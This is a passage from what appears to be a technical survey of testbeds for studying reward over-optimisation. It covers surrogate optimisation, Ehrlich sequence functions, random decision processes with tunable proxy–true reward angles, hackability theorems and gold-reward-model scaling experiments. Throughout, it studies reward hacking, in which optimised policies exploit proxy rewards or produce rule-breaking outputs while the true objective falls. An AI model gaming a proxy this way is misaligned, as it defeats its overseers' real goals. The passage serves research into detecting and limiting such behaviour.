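
Holly and colleagues conclude that a larger shift hurts generative models more. This is true in absolute terms, since the generative methods got worse by 0.13 and the surrogate methods by 0.06. As a share of the initial distance, though, the surrogate methods got worse by 55% and the generative ones by 39%. The averages also need some caution, because in the hypervolume results for the standard tasks the nine surrogate methods have only five distinct sets of figures, and three methods agree to the last printed digit on every ZDT problem. If the same duplication affects this experiment, the surrogate average counts some results two or three times.

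As the data got worse, the surrogate methods moved further from the data, with the MMD rising from 0.67 to 0.94, while the generative models' MMD fell from 0.67 to 0.59. The generative models were failing to extrapolate. This is a different problem from over-optimisation, because a method that stays near poor data will produce poor solutions even if it doesn't exploit a proxy.

The table cannot show over-optimisation for the surrogate methods either. Each row uses a new training set and model and reports only the final solutions, so the amount of optimisation does not vary. To look for a turning point, a researcher would keep the surrogate fixed and evaluate every generation on the true objectives, which takes only 12,800 evaluations for 50 generations of 256 solutions.

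The results for the unmodified ZDT4 are better evidence. The best training solutions were 0.05 from the front on average. The surrogate methods ended between 0.68 and 0.97 away, and the generative models between 0.39 and 0.56. Staying close to the data helped here, unlike on most of the other problems. On DTLZ3, every method also ended further from the front than the best training solutions, which were 0.34 away, although the hypervolumes had barely changed.

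### Differences from reward modelling

These surrogates learn from exact objective values, whereas most reward models learn from comparisons. The offline methods don't depend on exact values. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers can train surrogates either to predict values or to rank solutions. To generate comparisons from a test problem, an experimenter could combine its objectives into one true reward, draw pairs of solutions from the data and simulate a judge's choices with the Bradley-Terry model.

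The scale of the objective would then matter. Objective values in DTLZ3 can exceed 1,000, and if two solutions differ by 10, a Bradley-Terry judge picks the worse one only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Nearly every choice would be certain, so the data would contain almost no information about how much better one solution is than another. The experimenter would have to scale the objective down until the simulated judge made mistakes at a realistic rate.

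The optimisers differ more than the models. NSGA-II looks for a few hundred good vectors for one fixed problem and can move to any point within the allowed range. Reinforcement learning trains one language model to answer many different questions, and it mostly strengthens answers that the model already had some chance of writing. A search over vectors may therefore reach a surrogate's worst errors much sooner than reinforcement learning reaches those of a reward model.

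These searches also have no KL penalty, and adding a term to the objective isn't enough to introduce one. A finite set of vectors has an infinite KL divergence from any continuous distribution, because the distribution gives each exact vector a probability of zero. This is one reason to compare the sets with a measure such as MMD, which stays finite. For results that resemble RLHF, the experimenter could replace NSGA-II with a policy that outputs a probability distribution over vectors, start it from a distribution fitted to the data, and penalise its divergence from that starting point. Best-of-n selection from the same starting distribution would be simpler.

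## Ehrlich functions: generated problems over sequences of tokens

Most of the generated problems above use vectors of real numbers, but language models write sequences of tokens. A problem over token sequences lets a language model be the optimiser. The model gives every sequence a probability, so the experimenter can estimate its KL divergence from a starting policy. That divergence would be infinite for NSGA-II's finite sets of vectors. The landscape is also more like that of text, since one wrong token can ruin a sequence just as one wrong character can stop a program from running.

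*Closed-Form Test Functions for Biophysical Sequence Optimization Algorithms* (Stanton, Alberstein and colleagues, 2024) introduced a generator of this kind for protein design research. Its problems are called Ehrlich functions, after the immunologist Paul Ehrlich. Most random chains of amino acids do not fold into a stable protein, so a laboratory learns nothing from testing them. A protein that folds may still need particular amino acids at particular distances from each other. Ehrlich functions imitate both difficulties.

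### How the score works

The generator first draws a random Markov process, defined by a table of the probabilities that each token follows each other token. Some of these probabilities are zero, which makes those pairs of neighbours forbidden. A sequence is feasible if it contains no forbidden pair, and an infeasible sequence scores −∞.

*Generative Models as Adaptive Trust Regions for Discrete Bayesian Optimisation* (Dodds, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) reports how restrictive this rule is for sequences of 256 tokens from a vocabulary of 20. A uniformly random sequence is feasible with probability about 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. Even among sequences that differ from one particular feasible sequence in at most 12 places, only 2.8% are feasible.

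A feasible sequence scores between 0 and 1, depending on how much it contains of certain motifs. A motif is a list of tokens with fixed spacings. For example, one motif in Chen, Stanton and colleagues (2025), in *Generalists vs. Specialists*, consists of the tokens 3, 16, 15 and 11, with the last three placed 2, 4 and 5 positions after the first. It can start anywhere in the sequence, and the starting point with the most matching tokens counts. For a motif of k tokens, of which m are present, the value is

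h = ⌊m × q / k⌋ / q

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and q is the precision, a whole number that divides k. The sequence's score is the product of the values for all the motifs.

Suppose there are two motifs of four tokens, and a feasible sequence contains three tokens of one and two of the other. Its score depends on q as follows:

| q | Motif with 3 of 4 tokens | Motif with 2 of 4 tokens | Score |
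|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At q = 4, adding any of the three missing tokens raises the score. At q = 2, completing the first motif raises the score to 0.5, but the second motif's contribution rises only if the optimiser adds both of its missing tokens. At q = 1, the score stays at 0 until both motifs are complete.

Chen and colleagues write a problem's settings as Ehr(v, L)-c-k-q, where v is the vocabulary size, L the sequence length and c the number of motifs. They also include an optional response function, g(h) = ah³ − ah² + h, which transforms each motif's value before the multiplication. At a = 0, the setting used in the table and in all their experiments, the function changes nothing. At a = 4, a motif with one of its four tokens present has a value of 0.06 and a motif with two has a value of 0, so a step towards the solution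 can lower the score.

### Why a perfect sequence exists

Randomly chosen motifs could easily conflict with the Markov process or each other. To prevent this, the generator draws a single sequence of c × k tokens from the process and cuts it into c motifs. It then picks spacings that let each motif fit into L/c positions. Every token may follow itself, so repeated tokens can fill the gaps.

In an example by Chen and colleagues, the sequence length is 8 and the motifs are (0, 3) and (1, 2). The second token of each motif must appear three positions after the first. The sequence 0 0 0 3 1 1 1 2 contains both motifs. Its tokens change only from 0 to 3, 3 to 1 and 1 to 2, and all three changes occurred in the original draw, so the sequence is feasible and scores 1.

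The spacing formula printed in the 2024 paper can break this guarantee for motifs of more than two tokens. It omits the running total that puts each token after the previous one, so a motif could require two different tokens at the same position. The 2025 paper has the correct formula.

### Results with a genetic algorithm

Stanton and colleagues used a genetic algorithm with a population of one million sequences to test how the settings affect difficulty. They started from a length of 256, with four motifs of four tokens and q = 4, and changed one setting at a time. More motifs or longer ones made the problem harder. Longer sequences made it harder only up to a point, perhaps because the motifs then have enough room not to interfere with each other. The hardest problems remained unsolved after 500 million evaluations.

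Precision had the largest effect. With motifs of eight tokens, the algorithm did much worse at q = 4 than at q = 8, and its performance collapsed at q = 2. It changed only one or two tokens per step on average, but an improvement at q = 2 can require four particular changes. With a vocabulary of 32, the probability of making those four changes in one round of mutation is roughly 10⁻¹⁶.

They then tried 512 configurations of the algorithm on a problem with q = 4, which took more than 200 billion evaluations. The best configuration mutated 3.7 tokens per sequence on average, up from 1. It did better in most runs, but some runs hardly improved, and most of the mutated sequences were infeasible. For a study of over-optimisation, q should probably be close to k, because we can learn little about a proxy from an optimiser that barely changes the true score.

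### Results with language models

Chen and colleagues first gave two language models a complete description of one problem, Ehr(32, 32)-4-4-4. With eight samples, Google's Gemini 2 Flash Thinking found a perfect sequence, while the best answer from OpenAI's o1 scored 0.0625. Most answers were infeasible or scored close to 0. Both were January 2025 models, and today's models are far stronger.

The main experiments used Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, which was given only sequences and scores. It was trained on pairs of similar sequences to turn the worse one into the better one. The model then rewrote its best sequences ten times in a row without access to the true score. When it generated several versions at a step, the one to which it assigned the highest probability was used for the next step. Up to 2,000 of the results were scored with the true function and added to the training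 data for the next round.

The comparison included the genetic algorithm and LaMBO-2, a specialised protein optimiser with only 314,000 parameters. On the easiest and hardest of four problems, all methods did about equally well. On Ehr(32, 32)-4-4-4, Pythia did best when trained with MargE, a loss function that Chen and colleagues designed to account for the size of each improvement. On the same problem with sequences of 128 tokens, LaMBO-2 did best.

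During rewriting, the model's own probability for a sequence serves as a proxy for the true score. Selecting by this probability often found good sequences but missed the best ones. Rewrites frequently improved a sequence early on but were less likely to help later. For models trained with MargE or ordinary fine-tuning, reward generally rose with probability up to 0.7, then fell.

This reversal may be a turning point, but it could also have arisen because the model was most confident when rewriting sequences that were already good. The reward in this comparison is the improvement over the input, and such sequences leave little room for improvement. Plotting the true score of the selected sequence against the number of candidates would distinguish the two explanations.

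The worst results came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The share of infeasible sequences grew over the rounds, and some runs ended early because the model produced too few distinct sequences. Many DPO models had a low validation loss but wrote sequences in the wrong format. Chen and colleagues say DPO suffers from over-optimisation, though they don't plot its training objective against the true score.

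### Do the rankings match real biological problems?

Stanton and colleagues argued that a test function need not correlate with real tasks, as long as it shares their structure. The evidence for a correlation comes from an appendix to the 2025 paper, where Chen and colleagues compared two small Ehrlich functions with three tables of laboratory measurements. One table, TFBind8, covers the binding of proteins to short pieces of DNA, and the other two cover variants of the enzymes TrpB and DhfR.

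They ran 64 versions of their genetic algorithm, one for every combination of four mutation rates, four recombination rates and four survival rates. Each version had eight trials per problem. They ranked the versions by median cumulative regret, which adds up the shortfall from the best possible score over a run, and calculated the Spearman correlation between rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones.

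| Laboratory data | Correlation with Ehr(4, 4)-2-2-2 | Correlation with Ehr(20, 8)-2-2-2 |
|---|---|---|
| TFBind8 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| TrpB | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| DhfR | 0.75 | 0.86 |

The correlations are strong, but all 64 methods are versions of one algorithm. Some, such as those that mutate each token with probability one half, are probably poor on almost any problem, which would produce some agreement by itself. Similarity to the real task doesn't seem to explain the pattern. TFBind8 uses DNA, which has four letters, but it correlates better with the function that has 20 tokens than with the one that has four.

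The two Ehrlich functions are also much smaller than those in the language-model experiments. Ehr(4, 4)-2-2-2 has only 256 possible sequences. The appendix doesn't test whether longer problems would give the same rankings, or whether the rankings hold between different kinds of optimiser, such as a language model and a genetic algorithm. In the appendix to *How Reliable are Intermediate Rewards for SMC-based Guidance in Masked Discrete Diffusion*, Christie, Moss and colleagues (2026) call the result "some evidence", which seems right. The result also comes from optimisers with access to the true objective, so it can't show whether turning points under a proxy would carry over.

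### Cheap reward estimates in diffusion models

Christie and colleagues used Ehrlich functions to measure a proxy's error directly. They studied masked diffusion models, which start with a fully masked sequence and gradually fill in the tokens. To steer such a model towards high rewards, one can keep 16 partly filled sequences, estimate the final reward of each, and repeatedly replace the less promising ones with copies of the promising ones.

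Estimating the final reward requires filling in the remaining gaps. Filling each gap independently takes less computation but ignores how the new tokens fit together. Suppose two neighbouring gaps can hold AA or BB with equal probability, but AB and BA are forbidden. Filling them independently gives a forbidden pair half the time. For sequences from an Ehrlich function's Markov process, Christie and colleagues could calculate both the independent probabilities and the correct joint ones exactly, so no error from a trained network affected the comparison.

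As the number of gaps grew, more of the low-compute completions were infeasible, and the low-compute estimates ranked partly filled sequences less accurately. In steering experiments on Ehr(32, 128)-4-4-4, these estimates did no better than best-of-16 selection, whether infeasible completions were counted as −∞, counted as 0 or left out. Completions from the correct joint distribution worked much better.

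The low-compute estimates also worked well when infeasible completions received the motif score they would have had if feasible. This score is a proxy that ignores feasibility, which did no harm here because the diffusion process produced only feasible sequences in the end. An optimiser that could write any sequence might exploit this proxy by producing complete motifs joined by forbidden pairs.

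### Limiting how far a policy moves

A language model can start producing infeasible sequences even when its feedback comes from the true function. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) trained a Pythia model with 14 million parameters on Ehr(32, 32)-4-4-4. They began with ordinary fine-tuning on improvements found by a genetic algorithm, then used DPO with true scores for each new batch. Without further control, more than 80% of the model's sequences became infeasible.

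Their remedy limits each sequence's probability to β times its probability under a safe starting policy, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The method uses earlier samples to estimate the share of infeasible sequences at increasing values of β, and stops before the estimate exceeds a limit set by the user. With a KL penalty, the user must instead guess how much divergence is safe. Moderate limits, which allowed more than 60% of sequences to be infeasible, gave slightly better final sequences than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer evaluations.

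### What a learned proxy would make measurable

Dodds and colleagues optimised a learned proxy on an Ehrlich function. They fitted a Gaussian process to evaluated sequences and used it to choose 8 of 128 candidates from a generative model. They then evaluated these 8 on the true function, refitted the proxy and repeated these steps. With 2,000 evaluations per run, their method beat LaMBO-2 in 19 of 20 runs and tied in the other.

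This setup leaves little time for the proxy's errors to misdirect the search, and the reported measure is the best true score so far, which can never fall. In their protein tasks, a neural network fitted to laboratory data replaces the true objective, and they warn that designs it scores highly may be unrealistic.

A test for over-optimisation would keep the reward model fixed, as with the surrogates in the previous section. The starting policy could be a small language model fitted to feasible sequences. The Markov process would be unsuitable because it gives infeasible sequences a probability of zero, so a trained policy that sometimes produced them would have an infinite KL divergence from it. The experimenter would fit the reward model to simulated comparisons of the starting policy's sequences, then apply best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning and track the true score.

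If the true score fell, its parts would help explain why. A drop in the share of feasible sequences would mean that the policy had learned to break the rules. If that share held steady while the motif values fell, the reward model would have misjudged the motifs. The experimenter could also create a known blind spot in the reward model by leaving infeasible sequences out of the comparisons, and then measure how much optimisation pressure it takes for the policy to find it.

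As with DTLZ3, the experimenter would have to rescale the true scores for the simulated judge, but here the reason is that the scores are too close together. Two of the example sequences in Chen and colleagues' prompt score 1/64 and 1/128. A Bradley-Terry judge that used these scores directly would prefer the better sequence only 50.2% of the time, so its choices would be almost random. If it used the logarithms of the scores, it would prefer the better sequence 67% of the time, and it would always prefer a sequence with a positive score to one that scores 0. The experimenter would have to score infeasible sequences as 0 and make the judge choose at random when both sequences score 0.

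## Random decision processes with a tunable angle between proxy and true reward

An experimenter who fits a reward model to simulated comparisons can measure the size of its errors only after training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) instead built each proxy at a controlled distance from the true reward. They used randomly generated Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning.

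At each step of a Markov decision process, an agent picks an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward k steps ahead multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is usually a little below 1. If the process is small, a computer can calculate the best policy and the return of any policy, so the experimenter knows the true optimum, as with a test-problem generator.

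### Building the proxies

Karwowski and colleagues used four types of environment:

- **Gridworld:** the agent moves around a square grid, and two opposite corners end the episode.
- **Cliff:** the bottom row of the grid is a cliff, and an agent next to it may slip and fall.
- **RandomMDP:** the transition probabilities between 2 to 512 states are random.
- **TreeMDP:** the agent descends a branching tree, where half of the end points finish the episode and the rest lead back to the root.

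Each environment had two randomly drawn reward functions, R₀ and R₁, with between 10% and 90% of their values set to zero. R₀ was the true reward, and the proxies were ten mixtures (1 − t) × R₀ + t × R₁, with t between 0 and 1.

A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state and action, so it can be treated as a vector. The researchers measured the difference between two reward functions by the angle between their vectors, after removing any part that changes every policy's return by the same amount. The angle is 0 only if the two functions rank all policies identically. Random vectors with many entries are usually almost perpendicular. If R₀ and R₁ are exactly perpendicular and have equal magnitude, the angle between the proxy and the true reward is 18° at t = 0.25 and 45° at t = 0.5.

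To vary the optimisation pressure, they added α times the entropy of the policy's action choices to the proxy, which rewards random behaviour. This is equivalent to a KL penalty of weight α for moving away from a starting policy that picks every action equally often. They used 27 levels of pressure, with lower α meaning more pressure. A second method, which makes an action more likely when the best proxy return achievable after it is higher, gave similar results.

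### How often the true reward fell

The experiment produced 30,400 data points, and the true reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of them. That figure includes every fall, however small. It also depends on the angles and environments sampled, so it is not an estimate for real reward models.

They measured the size of a fall on a scale where the worst policy has a true reward of 0 and the best has 1. In follow-up experiments with random transitions, the average fall was only about 0.01 to 0.03, counting runs without a fall as 0. These experiments varied one setting at a time:

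- **Angle:** proxies further from the true reward led to larger falls and earlier turning points. The angle explained 8% of the variation in the size of the fall and 12% of the variation in the position of the peak. The researchers did not report the share of runs with a fall at each angle.
- **Discount factor:** the fitted average fall rose from 0.003 at γ = 0, where the agent considers only the next reward, to 0.010 at γ = 1.
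- **Number of states:** there was no significant effect.
- **Number of actions:** more actions went with slightly smaller falls.

Falls also seemed to differ between types of environment, but the researchers warn that this difference may be spurious because they did not hold the other settings constant in that comparison.

### Why the true reward turns

A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps discounted. The visit counts of all policies form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and corners, and each corner corresponds to a policy that never randomises. A policy's return is the sum of each visit count times the matching reward. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction in this space, and the best policy is the point furthest in that direction.

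Suppose a garden sprinkler can run each morning and each noon. Its policy is a point (x, y) in a square, where x is the share of mornings on which it runs and y is the share of noons. Watering in the morning is worth 4 and watering at noon is worth −1 because it wastes water, so the true reward per day is 4x − y. The proxy is a soil-moisture reading, 2x + y. The angle between the true reward's direction, (4, −1), and the proxy's, (2, 1), is 41°.

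Steepest ascent moves in whichever permitted direction raises the proxy fastest. From the centre of the square, it heads in the direction (2, 1) until it meets the wall at x = 1. It cannot raise x any further, so it slides along the wall towards y = 1:

| Position | x | y | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Meets the wall | 1 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 3.25 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

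The proxy's direction never changes, but the wall removes the part of the movement that was useful. In general, if the angle is below 90°, the true reward rises at first from any point inside the polytope, but it may start to fall at each new wall. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The movement therefore turns further away from the proxy's direction, which makes a fall more likely later.

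The direction of the proxy's error matters as well as its size. If the true reward were 2x + 5y, the angle would be 42°, almost the same as before, but the true reward would rise all the way to the end. This may be one reason the angle explained so little of the variation in the experiments.

The drop in true reward also depends on the optimiser's path. With the entropy bonus, the sprinkler's policy curves towards the corner instead of meeting the wall abruptly. Its true reward peaks at 3.05 rather than 3.25 before falling to 3, so the drop is a fifth as large, although the proxy and the end point are the same.

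The conference version of the paper (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) includes an example with two states, two actions and two proxies. Only one of the proxies makes the true reward fall when optimised. In the printed reward tables, this proxy is the farther of the two from the true reward, with the other almost exactly halfway between them, although the text describes the harmful proxy as the closer one. The example therefore supports the geometric account, in which more distant proxies are more dangerous.

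### When to stop

Suppose the experimenter knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. The true reward could then be any direction within θ of the proxy. If the optimiser's current direction is more than 90° − θ from the proxy, at least one of these possible true rewards is falling. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

(gain in proxy) / (distance moved) < sin θ × (length of the proxy's vector).

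For the sprinkler, the proxy's vector has a length of 2.24, so with θ = 41° the threshold is about 1.46. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit of distance on the way to the wall and 1 per unit along it. Since 1 is below the threshold, the rule stops the sprinkler at the wall, where its true reward is highest.

Karwowski and colleagues prove that the rule prevents any fall in true reward if the bound on the angle is correct. If the proxy's gain per unit of distance also never increases, the stopping point has the best worst-case true reward on the path. In their experiments, the rule prevented a fall every time. The published pseudocode has the inequality the wrong way round and would stop before the first step, so implementations should use the formula instead.

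The rule often stops too early. If the sprinkler's true reward were 4x + y, which is also within 41° of the proxy, stopping at the wall would give 4.75 instead of 5. The losses in the experiments were much larger. These are the figures for training with the entropy bonus:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Gridworld, rewards built around a safe path | 41% | 36% |
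| Gridworld, other random rewards | 29% | 21% |
| TreeMDP | 20% | 10% |
| RandomMDP | 10% | 0.1% |

Stopping could lose more true reward than over-optimisation would have. For runs where the true reward would have fallen, Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the size of that fall to the reward lost by stopping. The line crosses zero at a fall of about 0.21, so stopping usually lost reward when the fall would have been smaller. They recommend the stopping rule where avoiding a fall matters more than good performance. They also suggest treating the stopping point as a signal to collect more information about the true reward and then continue, much as engineers re-evaluate solutions when a surrogate becomes unreliable.

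### Proxies that can never be exploited

A proxy that needs no stopping rule would be better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy and a true reward hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and no improvement in the proxy can lower the true reward.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each room cleaned. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward ranks it below. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot doesn't choose which rooms to clean at random.

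This changes if the robot can randomise. Suppose one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, while another cleans only the attic. The first has the higher true reward, 1.5 against 1, but the lower proxy reward, 0.5 against 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite decision process. If all randomised policies are allowed, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives all policies the same return. This is because a policy in the interior of the polytope can move a little in any direction, and if the two reward directions differ by even 1°, some movement raises one reward and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because these sets also have an interior.

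Skalse and colleagues state that a useful unhackable proxy exists for every finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts do not all lie on one line. A set of two policies shows why the condition is necessary. If the true reward ranks one policy above the other, a proxy with the same ranking is no different from the true reward on this set, a proxy with the reverse ranking is hackable, and a proxy that ranks them equally is uninformative.

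The theorem is much less useful for predicting harm. In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, every proxy that ranked policies differently from the true reward was hackable, yet the true reward fell in only 19.3% of cases. The cleaning robot's two-room proxy is also hackable once randomised policies are allowed, but steepest ascent from the centre raises the true reward from 1.5 to 2.5 without ever lowering it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also points out that hackability alone doesn't show whether the resulting policy is good or bad. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, and suggest weighting pairs of policies by how likely the optimiser is to encounter them. But they still conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable and so "cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than their theorem.

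### The angle as a setting for generated problems

WFG and GPD have settings for the shape of the front and the difficulty of the search, but not for the error of a proxy. The angle would add that setting, and it applies to their problems with little change. Choosing one solution from a large finite set is a decision process with a single state, where each solution is an action. The cosine of the angle between the proxy and the true objective is then their correlation across the solutions.

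This lets us calculate the angle for two proxies from the section on added errors. The proxy with independent normal noise of the same variance as the true value is 45° from the true objective. The narrow exploit, where 0.1% of solutions are worthless but score 2, is only 12.5° away.

Suppose the optimiser starts with equal probability on every solution, follows steepest ascent, and uses the stopping rule with the exact angle as its bound:

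| Proxy | Angle | True value when the rule stops | True value at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow exploit | 12.5° | 0.87 | 0 |
| Normal noise, 10,000 solutions | 45° | 0.57 | 2.72 |

The rule works very well on the exploit, where the highest true value on the path is 0.88. With normal noise, it loses most of the possible gain, because the true value would not have fallen without it.

The result for the exploit depends on knowing the angle. A sample of 300 solutions has a 74% chance of containing no exploit, and in such a sample the correlation between proxy and true reward is exactly 1. Someone who used that correlation to set the bound would choose 0°, and the rule would never stop the optimiser. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang et al., 2025) describes the same danger for learned rewards, which can have low error on their training data and still produce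 a policy far worse than the best one.

One reader raised a related objection in a comment on the researchers' Alignment Forum post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. The reader argued that Goodhart's law is about proxies that break down completely in new situations, whereas a bound on the angle assumes that they remain roughly right. The exploit shows that this is only partly true, because a proxy can fail completely on a few solutions and still have a small angle. But the objection does apply to the experiments, where random mixing spreads the error over many states and rarely concentrates it in a few. Another commenter noted that training a language model is probably very unlike steepest ascent on visit counts.

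Even a very small angle can be dangerous in a process with many steps. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), reaching the goal earns a large reward but commits the agent to a long stay in an ordinary state. The proxy also gives a reward one-twentieth as large for a state that is only a means to the goal. An agent that maximises the proxy stays in that state forever and never reaches the goal.

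Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the angle with the correlation between proxy and true reward over the states and actions that a starting policy visits. The correlation is easier to estimate in a large problem, and it gives little weight to situations that the starting policy rarely reaches. They count a proxy as hacked only if optimising it leaves the true reward below the starting policy's. They prove that a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence guarantees a minimum improvement in true reward, and that a higher correlation allows a weaker penalty. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) varies the correlation in its experiments. Its method, which trains against a worst-case reward, did better on average than Laidlaw and colleagues' method over a wide range of correlations.

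In a WFG or GPD problem, the designer could produce any angle θ below 90° by adding an uncorrelated error to the true objective, with a standard deviation tan θ times the objective's own. At 12.5°, that ratio would be 0.22. Independent, normally distributed error of that size would never make the true value fall, unlike the exploit at the same angle. The designer would therefore also need a setting for how much of the error is concentrated in a few high-scoring solutions.

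## A large reward model standing in for human judgement

Every testbed so far has a true objective that can be written as a formula. Ordinary text has no such formula, so researchers often use a large, fixed reward model, called the gold reward model, to define the true objective. Gao and colleagues developed the method in 2022, and many later experiments follow it closely.

### The original experiment

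A language model writes two answers to each prompt. The gold model scores both, and the higher-scoring answer is labelled as preferred. The researchers then train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these comparisons. They optimise a policy against the proxy and use the gold model only to measure the result.

All the models in Gao and colleagues' experiment came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion, and the policy had 1.2 billion in most runs. The researchers reserved 10,000 of the 100,000 comparisons for testing the proxies. They shifted the gold scores so that the starting policy averaged 0, and scaled them to a variance of 1.

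The experiments used two methods to optimise the proxy score: best-of-n selection, with n up to 60,000, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. With both methods, the gold score first rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising.

### Two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R follows a simple curve if one plots it against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

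- best-of-n: R = d × (α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000. It predicted the new scores well, which is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so the turning point is at d = α/(2β) and the gold score there is α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the peak score, but that is the peak's location.) The paper shows its values of α and β only in charts, so take α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration:

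| n | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 5.00 | 0 |

The first hundred samples bring 94% of the possible gain, and the loss after the turning point is slow. The turning point is also very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.15 moves it from 1,400 samples to about 180,000.

For reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.15, the peak score is 1.55, at d = 10.3 and a KL divergence of 106. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it probably fails very close to the starting policy, as Gao and colleagues note.

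### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger proxies were harder to over-optimise. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of α fitted every proxy size, and β fell smoothly as the proxies grew, which makes the peak higher and later. Gao and colleagues attribute β mostly to extremal Goodhart, which would mean larger proxies are more reliable on answers unlike those in their training data.

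More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were little better than chance. Training repeatedly on the same comparisons made almost no difference. The average penalty on held-out comparisons, which is 0.693 for random guessing, was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four passes. After one pass through 8,000 comparisons, it was 0.655.

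Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for how α and β change with the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* looks for one with current models. Its gold model has 70 billion parameters, its proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion, and the number of comparisons, M, runs from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, the researchers took the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in line with √(ln M). The square-root form has an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy, but a plain logarithm reaches 0.990 and fits slightly better when the labels are noisy. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts as much as from the number of comparisons.

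The square root comes from a theorem about normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ. If the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most K, its average gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. A policy can therefore do little better than pick the best of about 2pM answers, and the expected maximum of that many normal draws grows as the square root of the logarithm. With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the data stop supporting further gains at a KL divergence of about 6.4.

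The theorem explains why the gold score might level off, but not why it would fall. To show that a policy can come close to the limit, the proof uses an ideal proxy that equals the expected gold score given the data. Maximising that proxy more strongly never lowers the expected gold score. Real proxies are neural networks that only approximate this expectation, so the gold score can still peak and then fall as they are optimised.

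Gao and colleagues tested policies of only two sizes, and size mattered less than they expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between its proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same.

### KL divergence as a measure and as a penalty

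The KL divergence is a poor way to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning, partly because it rises only logarithmically with n in best-of-n but rose roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty.

Another reason is that a policy can change in ways that affect neither reward. Suppose the starting policy opens one answer in 1,000 with the word "Certainly", and both reward models ignore that word. A policy that always opens with it has a KL divergence of at least 6.9, about the same as best-of-n with n = 2,700, but this change raises neither reward. Conversely, a small, targeted change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL divergence.

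When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning needed a higher proxy score at first to reach the same gold score, but its gold score eventually peaked higher.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also tested a KL penalty during training. At a given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged. It made training settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping early would. The paper warns that this result may depend heavily on the training settings.

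### Noisy labels and ensembles

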